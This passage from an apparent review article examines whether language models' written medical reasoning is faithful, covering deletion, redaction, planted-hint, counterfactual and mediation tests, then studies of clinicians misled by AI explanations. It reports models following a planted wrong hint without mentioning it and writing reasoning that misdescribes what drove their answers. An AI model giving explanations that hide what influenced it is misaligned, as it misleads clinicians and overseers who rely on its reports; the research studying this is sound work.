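Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave six language models 150 questions from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Each model chose an answer and listed the clinical concepts behind it. The researchers then removed one cited concept at a time from the question and asked again. A question's score is the share of cited concepts whose removal changes the answer:

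score = (number of cited concepts *c* for which *A*(*q* without *c*) ≠ *A*(*q*)) / (number of cited concepts)

Here *A*(*q*) is the model's answer to question *q*. A score of 1 means the answer changed every time, and 0 means it never did.

Their worked example is a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. The task is to predict what further tests would most likely show. GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone, which fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder that can affect the heart, the palate and the glands that control calcium.

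| Concept the model cited | Answer after removal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Congenital dysmorphic features (jaw and palate) | Same | Not used |
| Cardiac anomalies | Changed to a sign of blocked bowel | Causal |
| Maternal substance use | Same | Not used |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed | Causal |
| Hypoparathyroidism | Changed | Causal |

Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the score is 3/5, or 0.60. But the last two concepts are diagnoses, and the case as printed states neither of them. Deleting "DiGeorge syndrome" therefore left the text unchanged, so something else must have changed the answer. Low parathyroid hormone appears only among the answer options, so removing "hypoparathyroidism" may have altered the option the model had chosen. Of the three cited concepts that were in the case, only one changed the answer when removed, so a score based on those three would be 0.33.

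Bolla and colleagues report that 23.3% of cited concepts were causal across all six models, although their figures for the individual models average 25%. Those figures range from 13% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 33% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. Cited symptoms changed the answer least often (19.2%) and anatomical findings most often (31.8%).

Stronger models did no better on a similar test. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 MedQA questions to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to reason in up to five steps and support each step with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quoted phrase at a time with the word "redacted" and ran the model again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. The test altered only the evidence a model quoted, not its reasoning text.

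Afolabi and colleagues also report that redaction corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong, and they take this as likely evidence of unfaithful reasoning. For GPT-5 the rates were 31% and 5%. But GPT-5 had answered only eight of the 100 questions wrongly, so the 31% is based on very few cases. Across all the questions, redaction lowered its accuracy from 92% to 90%.

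### Planting a hint

The same three models also took a medical version of the hint test, which earlier studies had run mostly on general questions. The prompt ended with a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B", where B was wrong. GPT-5 chose the hinted option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91% to 26%, and the accuracy of the other two fell by even more.

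Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51 of the 100 cases, while GPT-5's and Gemini's never mentioned it. Claude followed about 80% of the hints whether or not it mentioned them, so mentioning a hint did not make Claude more critical of it.

The experiment probably exaggerates both problems. The hint flatly stated which answer was correct, and a model trained to follow instructions may tend to go along with it. The prompt asked for only two to four sentences of reasoning, which left little room to mention the hint, and the keyword search for such mentions could miss subtle ones. A less direct influence had almost no effect. When the correct answer to three example questions was always option B, the models wrongly chose B for the next question in at most 2% of cases, although a similar pattern had misled the models that Turpin and colleagues tested in 2023.

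*Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations* (Moll, Graf and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision-language models in this way on chest radiographs. The researchers added cues such as an invented radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer or a box drawn on the film. An automatic evaluator then scored the explanations, partly on whether they attributed the answer to what had influenced it. Proprietary models scored 25.0% on attribution and open-source models 1.4%, even though some open-source models gave equally accurate answers. Written cues shifted the explanations more than cues in the image.

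Four radiologists checked the evaluator. Its attribution scores agreed well with theirs (a rank correlation of 0.67), but its scores for how confident an explanation sounded barely agreed (0.09). Moll and colleagues also found that an explanation could acknowledge a planted cue and still have little basis in the image.

### Changing the facts of the case

A researcher can also reverse a fact, rather than delete it, and check whether the reasoning changes to match. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B chose acetazolamide. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic", which made it a different illness. The model's new reasoning still discussed acute mountain sickness, and its answer stayed the same.

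They made 10,615 such edits for 11 models with public weights. The edits changed the patient's age or sex, negated a finding ("reports fever" became "does not report fever") or reversed a description of severity. For each edit, they recorded whether the new reasoning mentioned the change and whether the answer changed:

| | Same answer | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the change | 7.6% | 2.9% |
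| Reasoning did not mention the change | 72.9% | 16.6% |

In nearly three quarters of cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the new fact. These figures come from a simple word search. When a language model instead judged whether the reasoning used the fact, the share was 74.3%.

The share varied widely between models, and a low share was not always a good sign. Meditron-7B's share was only 25.6%, but mostly because its answers often changed while its reasoning did not mention the edit. BioMistral-7B had the highest share, 95.9%, and wrote so little that it could hardly have mentioned anything.

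Xu and colleagues also edited the reasoning in 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. They cut it short, deleted or reordered steps, changed numbers or inserted an irrelevant sentence, then let the model continue to an answer. The median change in accuracy was about zero. Nine of the models also answered without writing any reasoning, and the median difference in accuracy was 0.4 percentage points in favour of answering directly.

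The editing test is weaker than it looks, because the model still had the question and could write the missing steps again before answering. The comparison with direct answers does not have this problem. Together, the two tests are good evidence that these models did not need their written reasoning for questions of this kind. Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative" and distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, which must also misdescribe how the model reached its answer.

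### Comparing influence with mention

A test that records only whether the answer changed can miss partial influence. Suppose a model answers "pneumonia" in 90 of 100 runs when the case includes a fever and in 60 of 100 when it does not. The fever matters, but a researcher who runs each version once will often see "pneumonia" both times.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, therefore collected 50 answers to every version of a question. They had GPT-4o list the concepts in a case and rewrite the case without each one in turn. The effect of a concept *c* is the distance between the two distributions of answers:

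effect(*c*) = Σ over answers *y* of *P*(*y* | case without *c*) × log [ *P*(*y* | case without *c*) / *P*(*y* | case) ]

It is zero if removing the concept changes nothing. In the fever example, if all the remaining answers are "heart failure", it is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31 with natural logarithms.

The researchers then measured how often the model's explanations presented each concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between this frequency and the concept's effect on the answers. It is high if the explanations mostly cite the concepts that changed the answers, and it falls when they cite concepts that had no effect or omit influential ones. Even 50 answers give a noisy estimate, so the researchers used a Bayesian hierarchical model, which analyzes all the questions together and shares information between similar concepts.

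One question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat and refuses hospital meals. The model has to choose a long-term treatment. Her mental status on arrival (alert and oriented) had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choice, at 0.32. Its explanations never mentioned this but always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

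On 30 MedQA questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The margins of error are wide (0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5), so the ranking is uncertain, but all three scored well below the maximum of 1.

All these models are older or smaller than the leading ones of late 2026. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and the studies by Xu and Bolla, from August and September 2026, tested mainly small models with public weights. Newer models could do better, since the pattern of B answers no longer misled the 2025 models, or worse, since a more capable model may depend less on its written reasoning.

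### When one reason would have been enough

The low scores don't prove that the explanations were wrong, because many of these tests can give an accurate explanation a low score. The man in the emergency department has a cough, a fever and a shadow on his chest X-ray. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia whenever at least two of the three are present. It uses all three, so an explanation that cites all three is accurate. But deleting any one leaves two, so the diagnosis stays the same and the explanation scores 0 out of 3.

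Good clinicians would also score badly on this test, since few would abandon a diagnosis of pneumonia if someone deleted the word "fever" from the notes.

Redacting a finding can easily leave enough information to reach the same diagnosis, as an example from Afolabi and colleagues shows. A six-month-old boy has repeated bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and large vacuoles in his white blood cells. The correct diagnosis is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. When the researchers redacted "recurrent bacterial infections", the next sentence still included the fact that he had been in hospital several times because of his bacterial infections. Even without that sentence, the silver hair and the vacuoles would have pointed to the same disease.

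Redundancy could also partly explain why Bolla and colleagues found that cited concepts were causal less often for correct answers (21.2%) than for wrong ones (39.8%), a result they call a paradox. Exam questions that models get right probably tend to contain several clues to the same answer, so deleting one clue would matter little. Bolla and colleagues suspect another cause, that models reach many correct answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

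Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that their single redactions give only a lower bound on how much the cited evidence mattered. Matton and colleagues also remove one concept at a time, and they acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated. The remedy is to delete reasons in combination. Five cited concepts can form 31 combinations, counting single deletions, so this takes over six times as many runs as deleting them one at a time.

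### Answers that change by chance

Random variation shifts the scores in the other direction. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can give different answers to the same question, and a deletion test will count the difference as an effect of the deletion. Xu and colleagues avoided this by making the local models always choose the most probable next fragment. Bolla and colleagues do not report asking the unedited question a second time for comparison.

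Their other results suggest that such a comparison would have mattered. They also asked each model every question ten times with random variation switched on, and on average about 88% of the replies agreed on one answer. At that rate, two runs of an unedited question will disagree at least 12% of the time. If the deletion runs used the same setting, chance alone could account for about half of the 23.3%.

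Bolla and colleagues also reworded each question in three ways meant to preserve its clinical content. This provides a useful comparison because a harmless rewording should not change the answer.

| Model | Answer changed after deleting a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 30% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 51% |
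| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 10% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |

For three of the six models, deleting a cited reason changed the answer no more often than rewording the question did. The comparison is rough because a rewording alters the whole text, so it may disturb a model more than a small deletion does. But the result still casts doubt on individual verdicts that a reason was "causal". In the newborn's case, one of the three rewordings also changed GPT-4o-mini's answer.

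Chance may also have contributed to another of the paper's main findings, that the more consistently a model answered a question, the lower its score tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.466). Bolla and colleagues infer that a consistent answer may reflect a stable shortcut. But the same pattern could arise in models that waver between two answers and are unaffected by deletions. If a model gives its usual answer 95% of the time, two runs will differ in 9.5% of cases. If it gives that answer 70% of the time, they will differ in 42%. The less consistent model gets the higher score, although neither used its stated reasons. Consistency is still weak evidence of good reasoning, but this correlation adds little to the case against relying on it.

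Their warning about agreement between models needs a similar correction. Pairs of models chose the same answer 81.2% of the time, while their lists of cited concepts overlapped by only 8.8%. But lists from different runs of a single model overlapped by just 3% to 14%, so much of the apparent disagreement about reasons may be variation in which concepts a model happens to list and how it words them.

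### Unnatural cases and unchanged answers

An answer may change only because the edited case is odd, as with a scan that has parts covered. A blacked-out phrase can suggest that something important is missing. Changing a patient's age can turn a 70-year-old with a long history of smoking into an eight-year-old with the same history. Afolabi and colleagues do not rule out this problem, though they cite earlier work by Madsen and colleagues in which redaction did not meaningfully change models' performance.

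Familiar questions cause the opposite problem. MedQA has been public for years, so a model may have memorised some of its questions and give the same answer however much of the text a researcher removes. The test would correctly show that the stated reasons did not drive that answer, but the result would not apply to a new patient, whose case the model cannot have memorised.

An unchanged answer may also be medically right. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions from the study by Xu and colleagues. For 98.5% of these questions, neither clinician clearly ruled out the original answer. Keeping the original answer was therefore usually reasonable, and the 72.9% figure is evidence against the models only because their reasoning also did not mention the change.

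Even omitting a changed fact from the reasoning can be reasonable. A doctor who treats a woman for pneumonia need not write that the treatment would be the same for a man, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model could take a new fact into account without restating it. The mountain sickness example is more serious because the reasoning contradicted the question, but the 72.9% includes both such contradictions and harmless omissions.

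A model that does react to an edit may give a harmful answer. The clinicians also assessed 75 cases in which an edit had changed the answer, and both judged the new answer harmful in ten. In one, a model judged a patient with signs of sepsis to be non-urgent after the researchers altered the patient's demographic details.

Some tests avoid the problem by ignoring unchanged answers. Atanasova and colleagues introduced one in 2023 that inserts random adjectives into the input. If the answer changes, the new explanation should mention the inserted word. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that an unchanged answer in this test gives no information about faithfulness.

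### The same edit with opposite results

In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) changed one clinical detail, such as the side of the body or whether a finding was present, in a model's own reasoning about a medical image. They then checked whether the model gave the answer that the edited reasoning implied. They presented each edited text both in a new prompt, under the label "Evidence", and in the place of the model's own reasoning, so that the model continued straight from it to an answer.

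LLaVA-Med followed the edit 33.3% of the time when measured by the label and 73.5% when measured by the continuation, so the choice of method would decide whether a researcher concluded that the model mostly ignores its reasoning or mostly follows it. The figures for MedGemma-4B were 55.9% and 61.6%. Chance cannot explain results this large, because the models always chose the most probable next fragment and harmless paraphrases changed only 1.7% and 2.8% of the answers when measured by the label.

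Bhowal and colleagues consider the continuation the stronger test, because the model cannot treat the text as someone else's claim. They conclude that both models use their stated reasoning in most cases. That conclusion may be too strong for LLaVA-Med, whose reasoning averaged fewer than 11 words. One example was "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image". If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, that sentence already contains the answer. An answer that reverses when the sentence is reversed shows only that the model did not contradict itself, not that it reached its decision by reasoning.

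The results for different types of edit support this reading. LLaVA-Med followed 86.0% of the edits that changed whether a finding was present, a change that usually settles a yes-or-no question directly. It followed only 17.2% of the edits that changed left to right, while MedGemma followed 47.4% of them. An error about the side of the body can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side.

An answer can also follow the written reasoning without being well grounded. When the researchers replaced the image with a plain grey one, both models followed the edited text more often. In those cases the text drove the answer, even though there was no film to support the text.

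### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that hint tests make written reasoning look less faithful than it is, because they treat an incomplete explanation as an unfaithful one. A model performs a vast number of operations, and a few sentences have to leave most of them out. Reasoning that doesn't mention a hint may still accurately describe other things that contributed to the answer.

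To support this, they applied several tests to the same texts. Three small models answered non-medical questions with planted hints. By the usual standard, at least 80% of the reasoning texts behind the changed answers were unfaithful, because they did not mention the hint. The researchers then gave these "unfaithful" texts two more chances to pass:

- They replaced the whole text with three dots. If the answer changed, the text had influenced it and counted as faithful.
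- They trained the model to forget one step of the reasoning at a time. If this changed the answer that the model gave without any written reasoning, the text counted as faithful.

For Llama-3.2-3B, up to 60% of the texts passed the test with the dots, depending on the hint, and at least half passed the forgetting test. Gemma-3-4B showed the opposite pattern, with more texts passing the test with the dots and fewer passing the forgetting test. So whether a text counts as faithful can depend on the test, and which test is easier to pass depends on the model.

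The tests disagree because they measure different things. A hint test checks whether the text reports a known influence. The dots test checks whether the text affected this answer, and the forgetting test checks whether the model's stored knowledge of a step did. The dots and forgetting tests are also fairly easy to pass. A text full of invented steps could pass the dots test if it ends "so the answer is B", and a text passes the forgetting test if even one step matters.

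Zaman and Srivastava also had the models write many reasoning texts for each hinted question. If a text omits the hint only because it is short, others should mention it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma-3-4B had an almost 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. The other two small models stayed below 50%. When the hint was in metadata or was a marked answer, more attempts hardly raised the chance for any of the three. A clinician normally reads one text and would not know that the model could have written another that mentioned the hint.

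Their last argument uses *mediation analysis*, which divides the effect of a hint into a part that passes through the written reasoning and a part that does not. Let *p*(question, reasoning) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. Then

direct effect = *p*(hinted question, original reasoning) − *p*(original question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = *p*(original question, reasoning written after the hint) − *p*(original question, original reasoning)

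Suppose the probability is 0.10 without the hint. Adding the hint to the question but keeping the reasoning the model wrote without it raises the probability to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. If the hint is removed but the model is given the reasoning it wrote after seeing the hint, the probability is 0.45, an indirect effect of 0.35. In this example, most of the hint's influence passes through the reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions the hint.

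Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects above zero for all three small models when the hint was a professor's opinion, so the written reasoning was not just a justification added afterwards. The language model they used to detect mentions of a hint found only 31% of them, but their conclusions did not change when they repeated the first two tests on texts that contained no words from the hint.

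A missing hint does not make the rest of an explanation false, but this is of limited help to the clinician. Suppose a family doctor's suspicion of pneumonia leads a model to write reasoning that favours pneumonia, and that reasoning then produces the diagnosis. The reasoning did drive the answer, but the clinician who reads it still cannot tell that the model was following the family doctor.

### No answer key for explanations

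Researchers can score a diagnosis against a reference standard, even an imperfect one, but Matton and colleagues note that there is generally no "ground truth" for an explanation's faithfulness, because nobody has a true account of a large model's reasoning to compare the explanation with. Perturbation tests compare it with the model's behaviour instead, but several kinds of reasoning can produce the same behaviour. When two tests disagree about an explanation, researchers have no independent way to decide which test is right.

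The exceptions are cases in which researchers know part of the truth because they arranged it themselves, as with a planted hint or the artificial brain scans that Jin and colleagues used to test heatmaps. *CheXthought* (2026) asked models to interpret a chest radiograph step by step but supplied no radiograph. Every model described abnormal findings every time. This result needs no interpretation, because the findings could not have come from an image.

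Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, set up a more realistic case. A model predicted whether patients with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease within three years, and language models turned its feature scores into reports for clinicians. All 307 patients had complete records, but Kamalov hid the results of costly tests such as brain scans and spinal fluid analysis. If a report stated that a missing scan would not change the prediction, Kamalov could check this by restoring the scan and running the prediction model again.

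Such statements were correct only 27% to 41% of the time, and a clinician might order or skip a test based on one. When a program checked each claim against the prediction model and sent errors back for correction, accuracy rose to 69% for the language models with public weights and 99.9% for a proprietary one.

The check works because the claim is about what the prediction model would do with a particular input, which anyone who has that input can test. An example is "The prediction would change if the scan were positive." The claim "I diagnosed pneumonia because of the shadow" is harder to check, because it is about how the model reached an answer it has already given. Running the model without the shadow tests only part of that claim, and redundancy, chance or an unnatural input could make the result misleading.

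Planted truths also cover only what someone thought to plant, and a real patient's record does not list the facts that influenced the model.

Most of the figures from these tests are also averages over many questions, while the clinician has to judge a single explanation. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) labels individual chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful and tests whether existing methods can tell them apart. The methods were not consistently reliable. Unfaithful reasoning was especially common in subjects that depend on knowledge and in stronger models.

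## What an explanation tells the clinician

Researchers can test a model's reasons by rerunning it thousands of times, but a clinician in the emergency department has only one explanation and a few minutes to judge it. Suppose the system diagnoses pneumonia and gives convincing reasons. The clinician cannot find out whether those reasons are faithful, but they could still be evidence that the diagnosis is right. That evidence is weaker the more often the system also gives convincing reasons for wrong diagnoses.

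### How far a convincing explanation should raise confidence

The figures in this example are invented. A system is right in 85% of cases like this one. The clinician finds its explanations convincing for 95% of its correct answers and for 80% of its wrong ones. Over 2,000 cases, the numbers would be:

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,700 | 300 | 85% |
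| Convincing explanation | 1,615 | 240 | 87% |
| Unconvincing explanation | 85 | 60 | 59% |

A convincing explanation raises the chance that the answer is correct by only about two percentage points, to 87%. An unconvincing one lowers it to about 59%. Bayes' rule gives the same result in a form that works for any figures:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (share of correct answers with such an explanation / share of wrong answers with such an explanation)

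The fraction is a likelihood ratio, which clinicians also use to interpret laboratory tests. A ratio of 1 means the explanation carries no information. For a convincing explanation, the ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, so the odds rise from 5.7 to 6.7. For an unconvincing explanation, the ratio is 0.05/0.20, or 0.25.

The clinician therefore learns more from an unconvincing explanation than from a convincing one, but unconvincing explanations are rare. Rejecting all 145 answers that had them would discard 85 correct diagnoses to avoid 60 wrong ones, so an unconvincing explanation is a reason to recheck the answer rather than assume it is wrong.

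If the system gave convincing explanations for only 20% of its wrong answers, a convincing explanation would raise confidence in the answer to 96%. Training that rewards plausible text probably makes a convincing explanation weaker evidence, because it makes the explanations of wrong answers more convincing too.

A clinician can also count the same evidence twice. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) points out that an ideal reasoner with all the information in a case gains nothing from an explanation based on that information. People overlook things, so an explanation can help them use the information they have. At most, it can add the difference between how well an ideal reasoner would do with the case information and with base rates alone. For example, an explanation of the film cannot distinguish infection from fluid if the film itself does not.

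### Testimony and argument

Suppose the system writes, "The shadow in the right lower lung indicates pneumonia." The clinician can read this as a description of how the model reached its answer, in which case it is useful only if it is faithful to that process.

The clinician can also read the explanation as an argument that the patient has pneumonia because there is a shadow in the right lower lung. The clinician can check the X-ray for the shadow and use medical knowledge to judge whether such a shadow suggests pneumonia. Both checks are possible, and the argument may be good, even if the shadow did not influence the model.

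Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps with an individual decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. They call faithfulness "largely irrelevant". Their example is a program that reports whether a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the program or solve the maze. If the program draws the path, the person can follow it in seconds and catch any mistake. But a faulty path would not prove that the maze has no way through.

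Fok and Weld list 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. In five of them, the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In 21 others, including the only medical task on the list, choosing a treatment for sepsis, the combination did not do better. In the remaining three it did, but it also did when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, without an explanation. Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves, already knowing the results, so the pattern deserves some caution.

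Few medical answers are as easy to verify as a path through a maze. A clinician can confirm a laboratory value but must use judgment to decide whether a faint shadow on a scan is an infection.

### True findings that prove nothing

An argument can fail to support its conclusion even if every statement in it is true. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, April 2026) includes an explanation that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote for the case of a 59-year-old woman. She had a mass behind an eye that had been blind for years, and growths in her liver and spine. Surgeons removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue for a diagnosis. The case description doesn't include a result from that tissue, but GPT-4 listed the operation under the heading "Pathological Confirmation".

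GPT-4 correctly diagnosed melanoma that had spread from the eye, and its explanation cited the woman's operation as support. A clinician who checked the record would find the operation, but the surgeons operated to find out what she had, so the fact that they operated doesn't confirm the diagnosis. The other points in the explanation gave the diagnosis some support.

To check an argument for a diagnosis, the clinician must confirm that the patient has the cited finding and ask whether the finding would be less common if the patient had something else. The system might cite a patient's shortness of breath as a sign of pneumonia, and the record might confirm that he is short of breath. But if, say, 80% of patients with pneumonia and 80% of patients with heart failure are short of breath, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the symptom does not favour either diagnosis.

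A clinician may take an explanation as an account of how the model reached its diagnosis. If the explanation for a pneumonia diagnosis cites an irrelevant finding, and the model really did rely on it, the diagnosis is poorly grounded and the clinician should trust it less. But if the explanation is unfaithful, the model may have used better evidence than it cited.

Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Explanations considered harmful*, tested how people respond to an AI's explanations. They gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles, each with an answer and an explanation from a simulated chatbot. Thirteen of the answers were right, but six of these came with an explanation that fitted the answer yet was irrelevant to the puzzle. In one, the chatbot correctly picked "flowers" as the odd word out in a list, but explained that the other words were colours. The correct reason was that they were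 all names of flowers.

The students did much worse on the puzzles with irrelevant explanations than on those with good ones, although the chatbot's answer was right in both cases. Their confidence did not fall significantly, which suggests that many of them did not notice the explanations were irrelevant. The study was small, and the two kinds of explanation came with different puzzles, so some of the gap may be due to differences between the puzzles.

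### Accepting the machine's answer

People often accept a machine's wrong answer even without an explanation, a tendency called *automation bias* that researchers first described in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

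| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The system was simulated, and a real product might make fewer or different errors. Still, the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms for which it gave a wrong suggestion.

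Automation bias also increases as an answer becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Explanations might therefore reduce this bias by giving the clinician something to check. US regulators have hoped for this, and in its guidance the FDA asks developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

### A visible fault that clinicians missed

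Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested that hope in a randomised trial, published in *JAMA* in 2023 and described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest radiographs. For each patient, the participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

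Each participant first saw two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half the participants also received heatmaps. The biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is a sign of age.

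Without AI, the participants were right 73.0% of the time. The predictions changed their accuracy as follows:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the heatmaps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost. This gain was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a small harm to a gain of about seven points. A biased model can also be right by luck, so the two rows only approximate a split between right and wrong advice.

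Heatmaps often fail technical tests, but in this trial they showed the models' real fault. Clinicians who took them as evidence of how the models worked should have discounted the predictions. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had made the maps obviously wrong and expected participants to notice. In the University of Michigan's account, she suggested that an explanation can help only if the clinician understands what it shows. A clinician who sees a highlighted spine may take it for noise. Each participant also saw only three predictions from biased models, which gave them few chances to notice a pattern.

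The biased predictions mostly lowered specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. In the pneumonia case, that error would lead to unnecessary antibiotics and perhaps a missed diagnosis of heart failure.

### Text persuades more than pictures

Written explanations should be easier to understand than heatmaps, but they can also be more persuasive when the AI's answer is wrong. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested both on 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest radiographs but were not radiologists. Each participant judged 80 radiographs, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's suggestion alone, with a heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both. The suggestion was right for 70% of the radiographs.

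Averaged over all the films, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants with only a written explanation were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Participants still preferred the text, and they judged the system with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the same classifier produced the suggestions in every condition.

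Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically accurate, which Kayser and colleagues explicitly distinguish from its faithfulness. This gives four combinations:

| | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate explanation | Convincing | Misleading |
| Less accurate explanation | Confusing | Revealing |

In a "revealing" case, the AI wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung, and its poor explanation helped participants spot the error. In a "misleading" case, it wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, but its explanation contained true statements about the film and the radiologists rated it highly. Participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the wrong suggestion when they saw a written explanation of this kind than when they saw none.

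The likelihood calculation fits these results. Wrong suggestions generally came with less accurate explanations, so the explanations contained evidence about whether the AI was right. Participants made better use of that evidence when they had both the text and the heatmap. In the "convincing" and "revealing" cases, the combination raised their accuracy by 6.3 points compared with no explanation. In the other two kinds of case, it seemed to lower their accuracy.

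People without medical training are even more exposed to persuasive text. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people to decide from photographs whether moles were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten of them. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four kinds of display:

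| Display | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Written explanations produced the largest gain when the AI was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. Overall they improved accuracy by 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the bare prediction, but only because the AI was usually right. If the effects in the table stayed the same, written explanations would do worse than bare predictions once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%. Below about 61%, lay people reading the explanations would do better without the AI.

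The wrong explanations usually relied on real but vague criteria, applied too generously, and rarely on invented features. One explanation cited the mismatched halves of a harmless but unusual mole. Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign, but a lay person who looks for it in an irregular mole will probably find it.

Results outside these trials are similar. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations made people more likely to follow correct advice, raising the rate from 69.9% to 74.6%. They did not help people override wrong advice. People overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

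### What expertise protects against

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph without a list of options. Without AI help, the physicians' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. AI predictions, which were right in about 79% of cases, raised that figure by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever kind of explanation came with them.

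*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from lead author Xuhai Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, calls this expertise "a firewall". Xu explains there that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while for a less experienced person the explanation can become part of the evidence. This is plausible, but the trial supports it only weakly. Physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have very little accuracy to lose, because one who would have missed the diagnosis anyway can adopt the AI's wrong answer without changing the score.

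A better comparison is with 320 medical students who did the same task. They relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. This fits the mammogram experiment, where experience reduced automation bias but did not remove it.

Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article about the trial, says clinicians "performed best" with a bare prediction. Physicians' accuracy rose 8.1 points more with bare predictions than with written explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant. Written explanations helped physicians in one way, by bringing their confidence closer to their accuracy. With them, lay people's confidence matched their accuracy less well when the AI was wrong.

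Explanations may add little for specialists. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when heatmaps were added, but the second increase was not significant. *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* describes a study in which explanations raised clinicians' confidence but not their accuracy, compared with ordinary AI support. However, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), an eye-tracking study, reports a gain in accuracy in its title.

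### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

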